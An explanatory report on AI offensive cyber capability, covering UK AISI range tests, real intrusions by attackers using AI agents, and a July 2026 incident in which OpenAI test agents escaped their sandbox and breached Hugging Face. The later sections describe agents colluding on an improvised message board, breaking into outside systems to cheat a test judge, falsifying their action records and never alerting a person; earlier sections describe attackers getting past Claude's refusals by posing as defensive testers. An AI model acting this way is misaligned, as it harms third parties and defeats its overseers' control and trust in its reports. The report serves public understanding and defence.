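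AISI's collection of tasks can no longer show where the newest models begin to fail, because the longest task takes a human 12 hours. AISI also has few human timings for the six longest tasks. The limit of 2.5 million tokens is one fortieth of what AISI allows on its ranges. AISI keeps this limit partly because the best models would otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon.

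Results from two other groups give broadly similar rates. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a cyber study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that worked with ten professional security experts. Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. At the 50 percent success rate Lyptus used, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could complete tasks that take an expert about three hours.

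All three estimates use the same basic method, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it might seem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 software tasks. He found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

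Fithian did not test whether cyber tasks behave in the same way. If they do, some of the rapid doubling up to 2025 came from models crossing a range of task lengths where progress is easier, which includes Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes. But the trend should then have slowed once models passed 30 minutes, and Mythos Preview went far past that point with no slowdown. The doubling time is rather uncertain, but AISI has good reason to think progress was fast and probably speeding up.

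### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its next major test, Zero Energy, which is slightly longer than one doubling at the February rate. The test simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped AISI build Zero Energy and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design. The design process included threat modelling, in which experts work out how an attacker might proceed so that the designers can prepare for it.

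Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted attack route. A model has to find weaknesses that the designers and reviewers overlooked, and nobody could be certain beforehand that a complete route existed. Zero Energy is meant to test whether models can discover and exploit such a route without human help, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

AISI tested three OpenAI models and published the results on 1 December 2026:

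| Model | Completed attacks | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models succeeded the first time AISI used the range. In a post that Constantin quotes, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

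GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Some news coverage compared that time with the five months people had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), an article on a British news site, rightly objects that building a test and passing it are different tasks. It is more informative to compare the two Astra models. Both cost roughly $10 to $11 an hour, so the newer model cost less in total mainly because it finished sooner.

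AISI carried out GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs between 10 and 13 November. The median run took 15.4 hours, too long for all twelve to fit into four days one after another, so several must have run at the same time. An attacker with the same model could presumably attack several companies at once.

The way the models succeeded also surprised AISI. Thesis9 reports that both Astra models carried out what AISI calls "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses about the network, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its ranges before. This suggests that the Astra models did more than try known techniques until one worked, which is mostly what a range with a planted route rewards.

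AISI's result of twelve successes in twelve attempts supports a true success rate above about 78 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, with 95 percent confidence. At a rate of 78 percent, the model would have a 5 percent chance of succeeding twelve times in a row, the usual cutoff for calling a result implausible. The result does not prove that the model always succeeds, since a model with a true rate of 90 percent would still complete all twelve attempts about 28 percent of the time. For GPT-6 Astra's eleven successes, the same method gives a lower bound of 76 percent, or 66 percent if the interrupted run counts as a failure.

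By the same calculation, Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts on The Last Ones support only the claim that its success rate is above 9 percent. The newer version's six successes in ten support a rate above 30 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra was therefore clearly more reliable on the harder range than Mythos Preview was in April on the easier one.

These bounds apply only to further runs on the same network. Twelve attacks on one network show that Astra can reliably get through it, but another company might have closed the weaknesses Astra used. Testing it on a dozen differently built networks would provide much better evidence of how often it could succeed elsewhere.

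Thesis9 reports that AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating, particularly the condition about carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. OpenAI had published much less evidence for that condition than for the one about zero-day exploits. Zero Energy provides much of the missing evidence, although whether it counts as "hardened" depends on how much weight one gives to the protections it lacked.

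### The limits of an undefended network

AISI misconfigured Zero Energy, giving the models more access to internal systems at the start than it had intended. The models had no login credentials, but AISI says they effectively began in a position of "assumed compromise", like an attacker who already has a foothold. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether Astra could have broken in from outside.

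The mistake affects the comparison with earlier results less, because AISI's previous ranges also began after the attacker had gained initial access. The head start also did not guarantee success, since GPT-5.6 Sol apparently had it too and failed every time. According to Thesis9, AISI cautions that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. AISI plans to separate the two problems in the next version of the range by starting some runs outside the network and others from a foothold.

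AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally make OpenAI's models refuse or limit help with hacking, so the results are evidence of what Astra can do but don't show what an ordinary customer could get it to do. OpenAI told The Guardian that it had tightened the safeguards before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra. This is some comfort for the near term, but AISI has measured a leading open-weight model at four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, and anyone who downloads such a model can try to remove its safeguards.

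The network was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A larger company has more machines to search and more dead ends, which would probably slow an attack. But it also has more forgotten servers and more staff who reuse passwords, which could make an attack easier because the attacker needs only some of them. AISI's results don't show which effect is larger.

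The models also had no internet access, which probably made the attack harder. A real attacker can look up documentation and download tools, but Astra had to use what it already had or build what it lacked, which may partly explain why it built so many tools. AISI had recently become stricter about internet access because agents in an earlier test had used it to act against real people, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains.

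The most serious limitation is that no security team was watching the network and responding to the attack. Zero Energy had automated security controls and was a considerable step towards realistic defences. In April, AISI had said that it would build ranges with real-time incident response, but Zero Energy still lacked it.

A team could have made a large difference because the attacks took hours. If GPT-6.2 Astra had started at six in the evening, its median run would have finished shortly before half past nine the next morning, and its quickest before midnight. A team working through the night would have had many chances to cut off a compromised machine. At the hearing-aid company, the analyst opened the alert at nine, when the median attack would have been almost over and the quickest long finished.

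There is also some evidence that Astra's ability to avoid detection has improved less than its other abilities. On Irregular's short tasks, GPT-6 Astra had a 100 percent success rate in network attacks, up from Sol's 94 percent, but scored 52 percent on evasion, compared with Sol's 51. A defender who responds could therefore reduce Astra's success rate by much more than its perfect record on Zero Energy might suggest. AISI has not yet tested this, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

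AISI still says that people should treat the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair under the conditions of the test. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time, so Zero Energy was too easy to show the limit of its abilities, and a larger budget, a better harness or internet access could only have helped. The description is less convincing for an attack on a real company, where a security team could lower the success rate. The NCSC issued a warning without waiting for a test against such a team. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which it published the same day as AISI's results, says that the progress of frontier models changes the calculation of risk for every organisation.

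In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that assessments now probably need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Adding defenders will be harder than adding more machines, because such assessments cost far more and their results depend on how skilled the defenders are. A model that a first-rate team stops within an hour might still get through the network of a company with nobody on duty at night.

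## How have attackers used AI agents in real intrusions?

Nobody lost anything when Astra got through Zero Energy, but since 2025 people have also used AI agents to attack real companies and governments. Unlike the Hugging Face intrusion, these attacks were each started by a person.

### The campaign against 30 organisations

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. It investigated for ten days, banned the accounts it identified, and notified the affected organisations and the authorities. Its report that November, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributed the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations. *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul,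 Weiss, lists large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among them. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins.

The attackers got past Claude's refusals by pretending to be a security firm running defensive tests. Their harness gave separate jobs to several copies of Claude, which mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic attributes 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work to Claude. People stepped in at four to six points in each campaign. They chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords on further machines, and the final choice of data to take.

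GTG-1002 was therefore a lightly supervised attack. The list of decisions made by humans is more informative than the percentage of work done by the AI. An agent that runs a thousand commands between two approvals has done nearly all the work by command count, but it still needs the second approval to continue.

Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Tests on cyber ranges partly hide this problem because software checks whether the agent has reached its goal, whereas real attackers have to check the agent's claims themselves.

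Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that other defenders can search for in their own logs. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised the omission and argued that existing products would probably detect the open-source tools involved. The news site BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical details and got no answer. The report first said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic soon corrected to thousands of requests, often several per second.

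The critics are right that outsiders can't check Anthropic's account, since only Anthropic has the conversations. Their objection that the tools were ordinary is weaker, because Anthropic said the new part was that a model operated them.

### Four days in Taiwan

The best-documented attack on a government became public on 12 August 2026, when the Israeli security company Dream described an operation against an Asian government it would not name. The Financial Times identified the targets as Taiwanese, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026). The next day, Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that it had detected AI-assisted attacks on government agencies in July.

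Dream found the attackers' workspace, an online archive of nearly 1,400 files. According to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, the attackers combined open-source models with two open-source agent frameworks, Hermes and OpenClaw. They told the models that the work was authorised testing, much as GTG-1002 had told Claude.

The agents worked in twelve waves over about four days in early July, with up to eight running at once. They mapped 21 connected government systems, cracked 85 employee accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*. When a technique failed, they searched public sources for another. They also scanned government suppliers, the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies, which falls well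 short of breaking into them.

The agents apparently did all this without exploiting a new vulnerability. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* attributes their success to badly configured systems, exposed administration pages and weak passwords. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck said in TechRadar's *World first autonomous end to end AI attack against Taiwan* that the agents "invented nothing new".

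SecureWorld called the attack "fully autonomous" in its headline, Dream called it "near-autonomous", and the ministry described a mix of manual work and agents. Cris Thomas of Semgrep, a code-security company, objected that "there's still a human in there somewhere", since somebody chose the target and set the objective. That is true of every attack in which people give the agents only a goal, so it doesn't show how closely people supervised this one. The ministry's mention of manual work is stronger evidence of supervision. Dream also concluded that the system had needed careful tuning, and the attackers could have made adjustments between waves. Most likely, people supervised the campaign but let the agents work alone within each wave.

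The evidence about who was responsible is weaker. Tenable reports that the operators wrote to one another in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. This is consistent with the suspicion of a Chinese operator but is far from proof. SecureWorld notes that neither Dream nor Taiwan has confirmed where the attackers came from.

Taiwan's monitoring did detect something, and the ministry says the affected agencies dealt with it. But Taiwan's cybersecurity institute didn't send the first warnings until 20 July. If Dream and the ministry are describing the same attack, as seems likely, the agents had finished before any warning went out.

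### Espionage with less autonomy, or an unknown amount

Other spies have used AI mainly as an assistant. In June 2026, the security company Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held exploits, the operators' logs and source code from victims. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) describes break-ins at government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan, and attacks on a chemical manufacturer and a telecoms firm in Taiwan. The operators used Claude Code and a DeepSeek model to plan ways around defences, rework exploits and write phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The AI mostly advised the operators, although the article's title describes the attacks as automated.

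The SilkParasite campaign against governments in Central Asia is a clearer case of AI in an advisory role. Greig (2026) reports in *China’s ‘SilkParasite’ espionage operation targeting Central Asia with AI-assisted malware* that suspected Chinese military-grade hackers used AI at various points while developing their malware. The security company Bitdefender discovered the campaign by investigating a suspicious infection at a government institution, when the campaign had already been running for almost a year.

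The most serious allegation involves ARTEX, an open-source agent framework for penetration testing, in which a company pays people to attack its own systems and report the weaknesses. On 13 November 2026, the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare and energy, according to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026). Three weeks later, the New York Times reported that US officials suspected hackers tied to China of using it to breach several government agencies. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) reports that the breached systems included sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use. *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) reports that the Department of Agriculture was also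 a victim.

China routinely denies such accusations. ARTEX can automate attacks and move quickly from one organisation to the next, but that is poor evidence of how much its users let it do on its own. They could have supervised the breaches or given ARTEX only a goal, and the reported facts don't show which.

### Extortion and data theft

Criminals began using agents at about the same time as spies. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report: August 2025* describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and threatened to publish it. The criminal directed the attack, but Claude made some decisions that directly affected the victims. It helped decide which data to take and how much to demand, sometimes more than $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts.

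The largest reported theft took place in Mexico between December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports Gambit Security's finding that a small group used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to breach nine government agencies. Gambit recovered logs of the attackers' prompts and calculated that Claude accounted for about 75 percent of the commands executed remotely. The logs suggest that people supervised the attack and kept writing instructions as it went on.

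Gambit's figure of 195 million stolen identities exceeds Mexico's population of about 130 million, so it presumably includes duplicates, dead people or companies. VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* states that the Mexican authorities had not publicly confirmed the breach when the trade publication Dark Reading covered it.

In a case from the second quarter of 2026, the agents had more freedom. A suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then used a coding chatbot, a prompt and some written instructions to set up a group of agents there. The agents stole thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours and fixed their own technical problems. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, traced the operation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). The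 attacker carried out the initial break-in, but the theft that followed comes close to goal-only operation.

### What Google saw during 2026

Google is unusually well placed to follow these changes because it investigates attacks through Mandiant and can see misuse of its own Gemini models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's recurring report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), draws on both, along with the group's other research.

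In May, Google announced the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented that by discovering the exploit. In September, Google said it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline in use against real targets. One suspected Chinese espionage group had asked Gemini to help design an automated system for the early stages of an intrusion, but never got beyond trying to build it. Google's September report covered April to June, so it doesn't contradict Dream's account of July.

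By 16 November, Google had found such a pipeline on an exposed server that also held stolen data. The pipeline was a multi-agent system named exploit_agent. Whenever a software maker fixed a flaw in certain popular web programs, the agents worked out what the flaw had been, wrote an exploit and launched it. Some notes in the files were in Russian, and the victims' data suggested that the attackers were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

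*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an attack with no human involved at any stage. It also quotes Google's narrower claim that the attackers used AI tools "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation". The server also held scripts for exploring networks and guessing passwords, which people may have run. So people supplied only a goal for the break-ins, but it is less clear that this was true of everything that followed. One note described the system as a "pilot", so it may have been an early trial.

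The system needed no zero-days because its victims were slow to install fixes. Models could already exploit published flaws in tests, but here someone had used that ability against live targets and left the system running.

### Attacks on the victim's own AI

Some criminals attack the AI systems their victims use. In September, John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, described them as a newer kind of group that targets these systems as companies install them. One such group, TeamPCP, tampered with LiteLLM, software that connects other programs to language models, in March. TeamPCP has since put malicious code into public projects that AI coding assistants copy.

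Other attackers steal the AI itself. SiliconANGLE reports that Mandiant worked on several extortion cases in which the attackers took companies' own models, source code and prompts. One group stole drug research and a model from a healthcare company and threatened to publish both unless the company paid.

These cases are hard to classify because the three degrees of autonomy describe an agent working for the attacker. Someone with a stolen password can copy a model without using any AI. If an attacker took over a company's own agent, that would count as an agent attack only if the agent then chose its own steps instead of following the attacker's orders. All of these cases would count as intrusions "involving AI", but perhaps none of them needed an attacking agent.

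### How common are these attacks?

The table leaves out attacks on victims' own AI, as well as the zero-day that Google found before anyone could use it widely.

| Intrusion | How it came to light | Degree of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion of 17 organisations | Anthropic saw misuse of its service | Supervised |
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic saw misuse of its service | Supervised |
| Mexican agencies | Gambit recovered the attackers' prompts | Supervised |
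| Hunt.io's case | Hunt.io found the attackers' servers | Mostly advisory |
| SilkParasite | Bitdefender investigated an infected victim | Advisory |
| Taiwan | Dream found the attackers' archive; Taiwan's monitoring also raised an alarm | Supervised, with goal-only waves |
| Six-hour credential theft | Mandiant investigated | Goal-only after a person broke in |
| exploit_agent | Google found the attackers' server | Goal-only for the break-ins |
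| US agencies | US officials spoke to the New York Times | Unknown |

Nine cases in a little over a year are not enough to estimate how often attackers use AI agents, and broader counts don't help much. Helixar, a security company, cites a figure from CrowdStrike, a larger security company, that "AI-enabled" attacks rose 89 percent in a year. That figure doesn't give the total number of attacks, and it depends heavily on what counts as AI-enabled. Taiwan's security bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day in 2025, so many that most must have been automated probes.

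Google's count of exploited zero-days is more precise. It averaged eight a month in 2025. Earlier in 2026 it averaged 11 a month, and in August it reached 22. AI may well be part of the reason for the rise, but the count covers all attackers, not only those using AI, and a single month could be an outlier. Counting published exploits would greatly exaggerate the number of usable ones. After the makers of PHP, a programming language for websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most didn't work and were probably AI-generated.

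Hultquist works on the assumption that every threat actor now uses AI in some way. This is a sensible basis for planning, but it includes uses as minor as asking a chatbot to correct an email. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, acknowledges that attackers are adopting AI but still emphasises fixing the human and systemic failures that let them in. Goal-only attacks were probably still a small minority in 2025. The FBI's warning about ARTEX and Google's November findings suggest that such attacks became more common in the second half of 2026, though nobody has published a reliable count.

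The known cases are also a biased sample. Four of the nine came to light because investigators obtained the attackers' own files or logs. Careful attackers leave fewer of these behind, so careless ones are overrepresented. Google says current agent frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", which makes them easier to catch, but tools that spy agencies build for themselves may not have this weakness.

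Anthropic can see only what happens on its own service. The Taiwan attackers used open-source models, and Google suspects a China-linked group of running open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into, where no AI company could watch the prompts. The malware catalogue Malpedia links 37 labelled groups to Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, though some of them may not have broken into anything. Public knowledge is clearly skewed towards people who use well-monitored commercial models.

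The number of failed attempts is also unknown in most cases, which makes agents look more reliable than they are. GTG-1002 is an exception, because Anthropic could see that the attackers had about 30 targets and succeeded against only a handful. The companies that publish these cases also sell security products or AI models, and reporting a "first" attracts attention, so they have some reason to choose dramatic examples and overstate how autonomous the agents were.

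These biases distort the proportions in both directions, but they make the total too low, probably by a lot. SilkParasite went unnoticed for most of a year, and Bitdefender discovered it through evidence on a victim's computer rather than on a server the attackers had left open. An equally well-hidden operation run by agents, whose operators didn't expose their prompts, might still be running, or investigators might have already found it and mistaken it for human work.

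## What happened when models under test broke into real systems?

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a security test got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. Both companies later published detailed accounts, so readers can compare what the models did with what each company's monitoring detected. The intrusion also provides some of the evidence that Zero Energy could not, because Hugging Face had a real production network with security tools running on it.

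### The warnings at OpenAI

The test was ExploitGym, and OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct connection to the internet. When agents needed to install software, they got it from a shared internal server.

OpenAI traces the problem to training runs in the spring. On 12 May, an agent that could not get a file it needed left a note on this server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into an improvised message board. By 26 May, some agents had used the server to reach the internet. At about that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.

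A month later, on 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights on the server. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert because something was scanning the research network for open connections. The responders worked out most of what was happening. They linked the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other machines. But the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

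This was probably the best chance to prevent the intrusion. The monitoring and the first part of the investigation had worked. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice, but an alert from a hacking test is easy to dismiss because the agents are supposed to behave like hackers.

Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overwhelmed the server and it stopped working. An alert on 5 July led responders to an unauthorised account and other signs that the agents had taken control of the server. OpenAI took the server offline, replaced it with a clean one and let the cyber tests resume on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet understand that the agents had been communicating, or why that mattered.

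OpenAI had repaired the server, but the agents' behaviour hadn't changed. Some agents in the new runs used a research model that OpenAI had trained during the weeks the message board existed. By 8 July, agents were on the public internet again and had set up a new board.

### Inside Hugging Face

On 9 July, the agents took over a machine that a customer was renting from the cloud company Modal and used it as a base. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, and posted the credentials on the message board. Early on 11 July, agents obtained internal data from Hugging Face's production systems, and that afternoon they ran their first command on those systems. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling a single process to having administrator access on several clusters, which are groups of machines that a company manages together.

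Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, the first on 9 July at 02:28 UTC and the last on 13 July at 14:14. That is four and a half days, but the company puts the time inside its own systems at roughly two and a half, in a passage that skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes. The agents spent the first two days elsewhere, setting up their base and looking for a way in. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of actions for each day:

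| Day in July | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's test environment and setting up a base |
| Friday 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face and spreading between clusters |
| Sunday 12 | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and using stolen credentials |
| Monday 13 | 1,130 | Taking data, trying to keep access and cleaning up |

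The damage was serious but limited. OpenAI found that agents had run code on 41 of the production processes that handle datasets, gained full control of at least one underlying machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, source code and internal messaging. noze reports that the agents reached five datasets with solutions to ExploitGym and CyberGym challenges. They read an internal database but did not change it, and network records rule out bulk copying. Hugging Face found no effect on the models and datasets that customers use.

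The agents could have done much worse, because they had permission to change Hugging Face's source code. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes, but OpenAI says an agent modified a private repository and opened a draft change. Both agree that nothing from the agents reached the software that Hugging Face releases.

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

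### How the two companies found out

Each company saw only part of the intrusion, and for a week after it ended neither knew that the other had the rest.

| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | First alert; staff investigate and let the run continue | |
| 5–7 July | Second alert; staff replace the server and resume testing | |
| 8–10 July | Agents reach the internet | Agents look for a way in |
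| 11–12 July | | Agents spread through the network; security tools produce signals |
| 13 July | | Security team cuts off the agents |
| 16 July | | Company discloses an attack by unknown AI agents |
| 17 July | Staff ask Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | |
| 19 July | Third alert; staff begin stopping the tests | |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Company confirms that it has already replaced two of them |
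| 21 July | Company discloses its models' role | |

Hugging Face has given two accounts of how it detected the intrusion, and they seem to conflict. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which the company published on 16 July, credits AI. Hugging Face uses language models to triage its telemetry, and it said that correlating several signals had exposed the intrusion. According to noze's summary of the company's technical timeline of 27 July, several layers of monitoring produced signals, but the system did not raise their priority as it should have, and nobody put them together while the attack was running. The security company Anzenna interprets the same timeline slightly differently, concluding that the tools did connect the signals but never paged anyone.

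These accounts are compatible if the AI triage exposed the intrusion, but too late or without enough urgency. The timing supports this. The agents broke in on a Saturday. Hugging Face cut them off on Monday, and on Thursday it wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". One of its announced fixes was to page a responder within minutes of a serious signal, "any day of the week". Most likely, the tools flagged something over the weekend and people acted on it on Monday, much as happened at the hearing-aid company.

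Hugging Face was also lucky. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who reviewed the agents' behaviour for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, could not find out why, but suspect that an outside process ended the runs. The attack was therefore already much weaker when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents more than a day later, so the defenders caused only part of the decline.

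Agents attacking OpenAI's own systems triggered its third alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the earlier Hugging Face intrusion. Between the alert and 17:37, when responders began stopping the tests, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained control of one of the machines running their test environment, and at 17:34 one agent solved its challenge.

While tracing this activity, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have the credentials cancelled and learned that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

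Both companies' claims are therefore true. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, and Hugging Face caught the intrusion first. OpenAI does not mention any alert of its own about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. It discovered the attack nine days after the agents got in, and 23 days after its staff let the earlier run continue.

### How models reconstructed the attack

Hugging Face could not realistically read thousands of machine-generated actions by hand, so it gave a log of more than 17,000 events to analysis agents. The agents ran on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Hugging Face could run on its own machines, which it used after commercial models had refused to help. They put the events in order, listed the credentials the attackers had touched, extracted traces that other defenders could search for, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says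 this took hours instead of the usual days.

The models helped the investigators work more thoroughly as well as faster. The attacking agents had encoded much of what they sent, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the investigators recovered once they could decode the traffic. If they had relied on the simple search, Hugging Face might have left most of the stolen credentials active.

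Hugging Face did not time a human team on the same log to compare with the claim of "hours", and it published the full technical timeline eleven days after its first disclosure. It also had unusually good evidence, because it recovered the agents' actions from their own logs on an outside machine. Investigators of a more careful attacker would have to work from the victim's telemetry, which is usually less complete.

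METR and Redwood's reviewers also relied on AI agents, because they had about 1,300 transcripts to examine and many were millions of tokens long. The agents made the review possible, but they also made mistakes that took a while to discover. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Analysis by AI agents is clearly useful to a responder who needs a quick list of passwords to replace, but it is less reliable as a final account of what happened.

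### What the agents were trying to do

Hugging Face believes the whole intrusion was, for the agents, "an attempt to cheat" on the test, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*. OpenAI agrees and says the agents were looking for the solutions online. The outside review supports the general conclusion but gives a stranger reason.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them found the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and nearly all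 the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An agent that concluded its task was impossible could either give up or cheat, and the research model rarely gave up.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without exploiting anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected its judging model to reject answers obtained that way, so they began looking for ways to fool the judge. They thought Hugging Face might have information about how it worked.

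Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Their analysis tagged 97 as wanting information about the scoring or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts. Agents could have several motives, but the main one was scoring for about 60 percent and solutions or earlier records for about 30 percent. The reviewers did not check these labels closely, and the two motives overlap, since a record of an earlier attempt might reveal both the answer and how the judge treated it. "To steal the answers" is a fair summary of what some agents wanted, but probably not most.

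The agents broke into another company to learn how to get past a judge that, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never switched on. They could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

The agents also worked together more effectively than their designers intended. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and others took on separate parts of the attack. To help the group, some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test. Of the agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent joined it. This cooperation is one reason to be careful when comparing the intrusion with a test of a single agent. Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but at Hugging Face a Sol agent could copy a method that another agent had already found.

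### Agents that knew they were out of bounds

The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but ethical concerns seldom changed what they did. One noted that breaking into outside systems was outside the intended scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset because that would be social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the agent that had proposed it obeyed the veto.

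None of the roughly 1,200 agents alerted a person, so a company relying on agents to report each other would have received no reports. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting someone. Some of these agents decided that reporting was not their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

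The agents frequently reasoned about getting past automated checks but very rarely about deceiving human investigators. They also tried to falsify the records of their own actions so that the judge would accept their answers. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, with falsified entries, all of which appeared to be small experiments.

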